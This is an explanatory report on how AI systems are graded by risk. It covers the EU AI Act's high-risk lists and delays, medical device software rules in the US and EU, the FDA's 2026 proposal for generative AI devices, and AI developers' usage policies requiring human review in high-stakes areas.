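The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, and requires any remaining risk to be acceptable. Two recruitment tools with very different error rates could both comply if their providers could justify those rates. Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more concrete. If a provider follows an official standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements.

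Under the Act, biometric systems are the only listed uses that can currently require an assessment by an independent body before sale. A company selling recruitment software, for example, therefore decides whether its product is high-risk and, if so, checks that it complies. National authorities can inspect the product later and order changes.

### Disclosure and the unregulated remainder

Article 50 deals with deception. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

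Official summaries often present these systems as a separate "limited risk" tier. Gasiola and colleagues leave that tier out because legal scholars have argued that it isn't a distinct level of risk. A high-risk system can also have disclosure duties, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants would. These duties do little to reduce the harm an error causes, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the answer is labeled as machine-written.

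The Act places few requirements on the remaining systems and encourages their providers to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Providers and deployers must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but the European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026 and no longer require any particular level of knowledge. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights.

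### Changing the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without a new law. In Better Regulation's copy of the text, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

The criteria for judging that risk include much of the expected-loss formula, along with several other factors. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how severe further harm could be and how many people it could affect. It must also consider whether someone can override the system, whether the people affected can opt out or are in a vulnerable position, and whether the result can be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also take into account the system's benefits and existing legal protections. The Act doesn't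 assign weights to these criteria, so two people could apply them carefully and reach different conclusions.

The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The European Commission can also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Under the Commission's draft, the list will be reviewed every year.

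The main limit on this power is that the Commission cannot add a new area. An AI system that gives the public tax advice probably falls outside all eight, so adding it would take new legislation, however serious its mistakes. Within the existing areas, one candidate for addition is tools that score applications for public permits and licences. The European Parliament and Council cite these tools in the 2026 amendments as an example of bias in systems outside the high-risk group, and write that such bias can effectively prevent certain groups from using public services.

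### A definition of risk without a method

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The expected-loss formula is one way to combine them, but the Act doesn't prescribe this or any other method. Gasiola and colleagues looked for a method in documents ranging from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines and found none. In practice, a provider finds its system's risk group mainly by looking up the use on a list.

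Gasiola and colleagues suggest that the Act follows a "severity-first" approach. Lawmakers first ask how bad the harm could be, and consider probability only for systems where it could be very bad. On this reading, Annex III lists uses whose possible harm is severe, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to cause it. Multiplying probability by severity would not produce the Act's groups. For example, the ban on live face recognition by police contains no test of how likely harm is.

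The order of these steps can change the result. For example, one system might cause a death in one of every 10 million uses, while another wastes a few minutes in one of every 10. A regulator who considers severity first will examine the deadly system and set the other aside, but one who considers probability first may never examine the deadly system.

The severity-first reading explains why the Act has lists and why it considers probability so late. It fits the exceptions less well, because they describe what a system does, not how often it causes harm. A program that only translates documents may be less likely to change a decision than one that ranks people, but nobody has to measure that. The reading also can't explain every gap in the list. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill someone, yet a general chatbot that a patient consults at home isn't listed. Gasiola and colleagues accept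 that choosing a method is partly a political decision, and the list is probably best understood as a political judgement about severity.

They also think the Act weighs a system's purpose and the cost of regulation against its potential harm. But lawmakers did most of this weighing when they wrote the lists, so the benefits of an individual provider's system count for little. For example, a recruitment tool that made fewer mistakes than human recruiters would still be high-risk.

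Providers still have to estimate risk when they claim an exception or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this allows "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the method that gives the most convenient answer and so places its system in too low a risk group. A provider that has seen no harm in 300 uses could report a probability of zero, although by the 3/*n* rule this record is consistent with harm in up to 1% of uses. A provider that treats no observed harm as no risk also has a reason to collect less data, because checking fewer uses makes it less likely to find harm.

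Authorities can reassess a system that a provider has declared not to be high-risk, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. But they first need a reason to look at the system, and the shorter registration form gives outsiders less information to question. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability in several ways, which would at least show how much the result depends on the method.

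Research projects already have a more structured approach, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. It comes from a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, which Alessandro Mantelero wrote for the Commission's research department. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people at risk and the difficulty of repairing the damage. They don't average the ratings, so good results on privacy can't offset a serious threat to equal treatment. The note is not official guidance on the Act, and assessors still have to decide what counts as "high".

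### Why the high-risk rules are late

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Their main reason was that the technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the original date would have greatly increased the cost of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published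 one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The new deadlines are fixed dates that apply even if the other standards are not ready.

The delay leaves people waiting longer for protection from systems that lawmakers have already judged to be high-risk. Someone wrongly rejected by a ranking tool in 2027 can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the tool's provider may not have had to test it as the Act requires. Pressure to enforce the Act has continued since the delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

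The delay also lets more systems escape the high-risk rules. If a provider puts a system on the market before the rules apply, the rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. According to the European Parliament and Council, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For tools built on language models, the exemption may not last long, because developers replace the models so often. But it isn't yet clear whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change in design.

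## How do medical device rules grade software by the harm of a wrong output?

Medical device law determines whether the AI Act treats the hospital's dosing tool as high-risk, and most risk grading of AI in medicine is done under it. Regulators designed this law for objects such as syringes and pacemakers, which can injure a patient directly. Most software harms patients only when someone acts on a wrong output, or does nothing because the output was reassuring. The rules for software therefore have to depend on who reads the output as well as how ill the patient is.

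### Device classes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, such as tongue depressors, must register with the agency and report serious injuries, but most can start selling without an FDA review. A class II device, such as a powered wheelchair, usually needs 510(k) clearance, and its maker may have to meet extra conditions, such as particular tests or warnings. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are in class III and need premarket approval, which normally means the maker must show in clinical studies that the device is safe and effective.

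The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For a 510(k), the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, by comparing their intended use, technology and test results. A new program for reading scans must therefore perform about as well as an older one, but there is no general limit on how often either may be wrong. If a device has no suitable predecessor, its maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA decides whether the controls for class I or II are enough to manage the risk.

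### The international grid and Europe's Rule 11

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that coordinate their national rules, published a grid for software that is itself a medical device. The grid grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
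|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. A situation is critical if the patient could die or suffer lasting disability without accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment. Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" care if it helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or identifies early signs of disease. It "informs" care if it only gathers information or sets out options.

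The rows represent the error cost in the expected-loss formula, and the columns are a rough substitute for the catch rate, because each extra step between an output and a treatment gives someone another chance to notice a mistake. The error rate does not appear, so a very accurate program and a poor one with the same purpose share a category. The categories have no legal force of their own, and each country decides what to require of software in each one.

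The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of class I software can generally assess it themselves, while the higher classes need an independent assessment. Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software mainly by the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default.
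- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Rule 11 contains no threshold for how likely the harm must be. Almost any diagnostic program could contribute to a death in some circumstances, as when an app that checks moles misses a melanoma. Official EU guidance limits this by applying Rule 11 together with the IMDRF grid, so that only software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation is in class III. In such a situation, software that drives care is in class IIb, and software that only informs care is in class IIa.

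In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 so that more software could be in class I. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the change. Under the AI Act, a program that no longer needs an independent assessment would generally lose its high-risk status as a regulated product.

### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, some software for clinicians is not legally a device at all. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a law of December 2016 took certain decision-support functions out of the definition. The software must meet four criteria:

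1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

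None of the criteria concerns how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt the patient. The law relies on clinicians to catch errors and requires only that they have the means to do so. A program that recommends chemotherapy doses could in principle qualify if it explains its reasoning well enough. Software for patients and caregivers cannot qualify, because no professional reviews the output before they act on it.

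In 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion to exclude software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. A developer could then have avoided device regulation by adding a second option that no sensible doctor would choose. In its guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA said it would use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Enforcement discretion means the software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it. The FDA could therefore reverse this policy without a new law.

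Urgency still counts against an exemption. The National Law Review noted that the new guidance still states in at least one place that software for time-critical decisions fails the third criterion, which may be an oversight. But the FDA also added urgency and the level of automation to its discussion of the fourth criterion. A doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if the software presents it clearly.

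In *FDA loosens AI oversight*, a psychiatrist's commentary on the guidance, Lazarus (2026) considers the change a bet whose outcome will depend more on how doctors use the tools than on regulators or developers. He thinks the harder task is making sure that clinicians still know when to disagree with the software.

### The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, does not change policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical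 Devices* (2026).

There are few products to learn from. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, though in March 2026 the agency gave RecovryAI's patient-facing app "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, identifies one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the two sources may differ on what counts as a generative AI device.

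The proposed grid has two axes. The first ranks software by what it does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes its four levels. At the lowest level, the software gives information without directing an action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes actions under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it takes them autonomously.

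The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that the FDA places advice about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. An autonomous system that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is riskier than one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

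The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees an output as more directive the more specific or personal it is, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot might also become more directive during a conversation, starting with what insulin does and ending by telling a patient how many units to take, so the FDA is considering whether to judge such tools on realistic whole conversations.

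*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Lenz's reading, more autonomy means less oversight, which makes an incorrect output more likely to cause harm. The first axis therefore corresponds to 1 − *d* in the expected-loss formula, the share of errors that nobody catches, and the second to *c*. Like the IMDRF grid, this one omits the error rate *p*, which the FDA would assess separately through testing.

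### Why the reader of an output matters

The FDA is considering rating software as riskier when it is meant for patients than when the same software is meant for professionals. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. If a program attributes chest pain to indigestion, a cardiologist can check the patient's heart tracing, but a patient at home has little to compare the answer with.

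By the same reasoning, an output may pose more risk when it goes to a generalist instead of a specialist, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A program that measures something or processes a signal may also rank higher, even though it recommends nothing, because its user often cannot tell whether the number is right. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the FDA connects this concern with the fourth criterion for decision-support software, which also depends on whether the user can review the output.

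These adjustments would move a product up the second axis, which grades consequences. But a missed heart attack is equally severe whoever reads the software's answer, though some readers are better able to catch the mistake. If the FDA includes the chance of catching a mistake in both axes, it may count the same safeguard twice. The grades would be clearer if one axis measured severity and the other measured oversight, including the reader's knowledge.

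Hall Render reports that the FDA is also considering two kinds of harm from tools that advise people whether to seek more urgent care. A tool that falsely reassures someone delays their care, while one that sends everybody to hospital causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually loses people's trust.

### Testing software somewhat like a doctor

Makers of ordinary software can test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as writing that for generative AI, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical." Medical schools have the same problem, since no examiner can test a trainee on every patient they will meet. The FDA therefore proposes a version of what doctors go through, with examinations first, then evidence from practice and continued checks.

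The examinations would be benchmarks, reusable tests that a maker runs without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker would choose those that suit the product's purpose and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, admitting uncertainty, asking the right follow-up questions, and answering consistently when someone rewords the question. One element covers calculations, including doses that depend on a patient's weight or kidney function. Hambrick and colleagues found large differences between chatbots on this kind of problem. Another element, for AI agents, includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

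The maker would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, because good results from the underlying model do not show that the product works. The experts who mark the answers would have to be independent of the maker and the model's developer, and the FDA raises the possibility that one of them could be a language model. The FDA also recognises that the questions in public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data, may be too easy to separate good models from better ones, or may not represent real patients.

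Evidence from practice could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, a maker could:

- run the software on past patients' data;
- run it alongside real care while hiding its outputs from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment;
- have trained actors play patients;
- have clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- carry out a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. It also asks how large the samples should be. Sample size matters because, by the 3/*n* rule, a small study provides little evidence about rare errors.

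When a question has no single right answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to evaluate the software and its user together, and whether to compare the result with what would happen without the software, such as a delayed appointment or no care. That last comparison would favour imperfect tools that still help patients, but it could also let a weak product pass where existing care is poor.

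The comparison with doctors has critics. Lenz argues that the two stages largely rename checks that device makers already perform, and that the FDA has not explained how a maker should set the standard for a product whose outputs vary so much. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

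### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance as patients or the underlying model change.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about versions is sound. If a company builds its product on another developer's model, an update to that model can change the product's behaviour without the company deciding to change it. The maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan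 for anticipated changes in advance, though Hall Render notes that generative AI may change in ways that are hard to specify beforehand.

To learn more about these models, the FDA suggests that their developers could voluntarily send it confidential files on matters such as training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the developer's file but would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

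Monitoring finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a product makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses and clinicians review a random 1% of its outputs. They will find such an error about once in a million uses, during which about 100 will have occurred. Reports of injured patients might expose the problem sooner, but only if someone connects the injury with the software. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously said that data collected after a product is sold can fill gaps in the evidence, but in practice has been reluctant to accept such data as a substitute.

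### The dispute over the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology firms.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two-axis idea but not the present version. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis, so similar products could be placed differently. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that if a small difference in description brings a much heavier burden,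 companies will design products around the boundary instead of reducing risk.

Both concerns are reasonable, but the remedies conflict. Clear criteria create sharp cutoffs that companies can design around, while a gradual scale leaves more to each reviewer's judgement. The Chamber proposes that requirements rise in proportion to risk and take account of a product's safeguards. It also opposes treating patient-facing software as riskier by default. It argues that a tool that collects points to discuss at a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The FDA's consequences axis could reflect that difference without a general rule about patient-facing software.

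In October, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing health care providers were pressing the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This position challenges an assumption behind the decision-support exemption. A doctor may be able to review the reasons for one recommendation, but cannot see how often the software fails across thousands of patients or whether a recent update made it worse. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, had already called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

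Patients and consumer advocates have pushed for stronger duties in several FDA consultations. When the agency asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies preferred the existing rules. In another earlier submission, posted on the website of the advocacy group Public Citizen, a commenter called for stricter oversight of generative AI devices. The commenter wanted makers to disclose how often they expect their devices to produce false content. This would give users an estimate of the error rate, which neither of the FDA's axes includes.

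Other advocates have asked who might be harmed. In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Abrams (2025) told the agency on behalf of Public Citizen that mental health devices using generative AI could save time and relieve pain, but that vulnerable people could also lose money and autonomy by using them. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026) criticises the August paper for never mentioning neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. The benchmarks would cover differences in dialect, accent and literacy, but a patient who describes symptoms in an unusual way could still get a worse answer than the average result suggests.

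### A sepsis warning under each scheme

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, can damage organs and kill quickly, so delaying treatment is dangerous. Suppose a company sells hospitals three versions of a generative AI program that checks patients' records for sepsis. The first lists a patient's abnormal results beside the relevant clinical guideline and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. The second sends an urgent alert that the patient probably has sepsis and needs assessment. The third orders antibiotics itself, under a doctor's supervision.

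| Scheme | Lists results and guideline | Sends an urgent alert | Orders antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Possibly not a device | Device, probably class II | Device, class uncertain |
| IMDRF grid | II | III | IV |
| EU Rule 11, read with official guidance | IIa | IIb | III |
| EU Rule 11, read literally | III | III | III |
| FDA's 2026 proposal | Non-directive, severe harm | Action-directing, severe harm | Supervised action, severe harm |

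The rules differ most on the first version. In the United States, it might reach hospitals without FDA review if it uses recorded results instead of signals from a monitor and lets the doctor check how it reached its output, though the urgency of sepsis makes this uncertain. In the EU, the same program would need an independent assessment, and a literal reading of Rule 11 would put it in the highest class, because a decision based on an incomplete list could lead to a death.

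The alert is easier to place in the United States. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a device. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and put software of that kind in class II. But the FDA's proposed grid would not settle the class of any of the three versions because, as Wilson Sonsini points out, it does not determine whether something is a device or which class it belongs to. Covington finds it unclear how positions on the grid relate to the three device classes.

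The schemes also differ on false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alert goes off for 40 of them and for 10% of the other 950. Staff receive 135 alerts, 95 of them false, and 10 patients with sepsis get no alert. Making the software more sensitive would find some of those 10 but cause more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore the alerts. Rule 11 grades the software by the worst outcome, so the number of false alarms does not affect its class. The FDA's proposal at least raises the question of harm from both missed cases and false alarms, and of how many of the 50 patients staff would have missed without the software.

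## What do AI companies' own usage policies require for high-stakes uses?

The company selling the sepsis program would probably build it on a language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company would then have to follow the developer's usage policy as well as medical device law. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that ban some uses of a model and set conditions on others. It applies in every country where the developer sells, and the developer can change it quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave about a month's notice of the versions that took effect in November 2026.

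### How OpenAI moved from approval to monitoring

In 2021, OpenAI approved applications one at a time. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a handbook for developers, explains that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it for review. OpenAI considered more than the harm that errors could do. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it ruled out programs that generate tweets, where most mistakes would do little harm.

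On 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch applications without waiting for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. OpenAI had previously learned what an application was for before anyone relied on it, but has since had to work this out largely from how people use its models.

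In October 2025, OpenAI adopted a single policy for all its products. The text, which the website Practice Source reproduced, banned "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version effective 20 November 2026 replaced "decisions" with "actions", which include transactions, submissions and any other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. The new wording suits AI agents, which can do things that might not count as decisions, such as filing a form or moving money. OpenAI gives 12 areas as examples, including medicine, employment, insurance and critical infrastructure.

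OpenAI also rewrote its rule on professional advice. The 2025 version banned using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), though some lawyers thought the rule had ended its legal advice. The 2026 rule covers only people who build or offer tools that advise others. A start-up that uses OpenAI's model to sell advice to tenants therefore needs a lawyer's involvement, but a tenant can ask ChatGPT the same question without one, even though a wrong answer could lead to the tenant losing their home in either case.

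### Anthropic's high-risk areas

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from automating decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing. About nine months later, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) included these decisions among seven high-risk categories for which businesses could use Claude if a qualified professional reviewed the results. The current version, effective 12 November 2026, lists eleven areas and exempts some favourable decisions from this review.

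| Area | Examples of what it covers | Decisions that can skip review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Telling someone what to do in a dispute | None |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition, changing a dose | None |
| Finance | Recommending particular investments, preparing a tax return | None |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan | None |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim | Paying a claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered |
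| Housing | Ranking rental applications, starting an eviction | None |
| Employment | Screening candidates, setting shifts or pay | None |
| Education and credentials | Marking an essay that determines admission | None |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list | Granting eligibility for a service or programme |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who gets a benefit and how much | Granting or continuing a benefit or service |
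| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of an asylum claim | None |

Anthropic bans the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions in policing and criminal justice, even with a reviewer.

In the eleven areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for its accuracy. A clear notice that AI helped to produce the advice or decision must be available to the person who receives the advice or whom the decision concerns. The hospital's dosing tool would need both the review and the notice. OpenAI asks only for "human review" and doesn't define the reviewer's qualifications or powers. Neither company sets a maximum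 error rate, so both rely on reviewers to catch mistakes.

Anthropic's rules for physical equipment are new. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

- move through places where people may be present;
- apply enough force to injure someone;
- control hazardous energy or materials;
- act on the human body, for example by giving a drug;
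- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shut-offs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Safety limits, such as a maximum speed or dose, must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

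An independent limit reduces the error cost in the expected-loss formula, whereas human review raises the catch rate. If a drug pump cannot deliver more than 10 units an hour, a model that orders 100 can do no more harm than one that orders 10, even if nobody notices the mistake. The limit doesn't help when the wrong dose is within the permitted range, such as 8 units an hour for a patient who needs 2.

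### A change in who counts as affected

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) restricted the high-risk requirements to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. It was unclear how this applied to a program that ranks job applicants, since only the recruiter sees the ranking but errors in it harm the applicant.

ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* quotes the clause in force at the time, which called for professional review of decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers". But a business had to disclose its use of AI only if it presented the model's output directly to those people. A rejected applicant who never saw the ranking might never learn that a model had produced it. The 2026 policy drops this condition, so the employer must tell the applicant that it used AI.

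*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, reports that Anthropic says the duties haven't changed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications. But for the job applicant, the change is more than a clarification, at least judging by the wording.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that automatically published content, including journalism, is no longer on Anthropic's high-risk list. Anthropic still bans disinformation, but a news site no longer needs a professional to check each article Claude writes, even though a false story can do as much damage to a stranger's reputation as before.

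### What the exceptions leave unreviewed

The exemption for favourable decisions makes sense because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may leave someone unable to repair their house, while one that wrongly pays a claim benefits the claimant and can usually afford the loss.

Suppose an insurer uses Claude to decide 10,000 claims, of which 9,000 are valid, and Claude misjudges 2% of the valid claims and 2% of the invalid ones. It refuses 180 valid claims and pays 20 invalid ones. Under Anthropic's policy, staff must review the 1,160 refusals but can skip the 8,840 payments. If they catch 80% of the wrong refusals, the insurer still refuses 36 valid claims.

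If an invalid claim averages £3,000, the 20 wrong payments cost the insurer £60,000. Reviewing every payment at the same catch rate would save £48,000, so it would be worthwhile only if each review cost less than about £5.40. Under the exemption, reviewers therefore work on the cases where they can do the most good. But the exemption also gives the insurer a reason to let the model pay borderline claims, because each refusal takes staff time.

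But the calculation depends on wrong payments staying rare. A fraudster who finds a false claim the model approves can submit more like it, none of which requires human review. Other policyholders then pay higher premiums. With public benefits, taxpayers bear the cost, and the recipient may suffer too if the agency later demands the money back. When a health programme has a fixed number of places, wrongly admitting one patient can keep out another with greater need. Anthropic's test is whether a decision is "wholly favorable to the individual", so it does not count these losses to other people.

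The exemption also applies only where the law allows, and an insurer that pays only part of a claim must still have someone review the decision. Loans and job offers aren't exempt, which makes sense because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower, and choosing one applicant usually means rejecting others.

Anthropic also exempts some work that leads up to a recommendation, including internal research and summaries. This exemption could cover the program that summarises CVs, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the program's treatment would depend on whether its summaries materially influence the decision. The recruiter could meet Anthropic's requirement to review a final ranking without noticing that a summary had left out a candidate's main qualification.

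Another exclusion covers business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. It probably covers a hospital's use of Claude to plan how many nurses each ward needs. A plan that leaves a ward short of staff could harm dozens of patients, even though the model never assessed any of them. The high-risk areas focus on harm to an identifiable person and largely miss harms that spread across a group. The rules for industrial equipment are an exception because they expressly include diffuse harms such as food poisoning.

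### Rules at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have set similar conditions. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously damage someone's rights in areas such as employment, health care and finance. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has required appropriate human oversight of decisions that could affect someone's legal position, finances or job prospects. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, also records that Microsoft has committed to assessing the possible harms of AI systems before deploying them.

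Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama models banned using them for unlicensed medical or legal practice, or to operate critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. But anyone who downloads a Llama model can run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see how they use it or switch it off.

### What enforcement can detect

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor what customers send to the models they host, and can cut off those who break the rules. Anthropic's previous policy provided for penalties if the company learned of a violation. Rijo notes that a suspected violation is now enough for the company to act, and that Anthropic has added warnings and usage limits to its possible responses. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

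None of the companies appears to have published figures on how often it penalises customers for skipping human review. Their published accounts of enforcement are mostly about deliberate misuse. Anthropic, for example, has described state media outlets and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

Missing human review is harder to detect than a request for instructions to make a weapon, which is visible in the conversation. A request for a drug dose looks the same whether a pharmacist will check the answer or a nurse will act on it immediately. To find out, the developer would have to ask the hospital. Anthropic has some power to ask schools this kind of question, because its contract for them, the *K12 Terms*, requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use of Claude.

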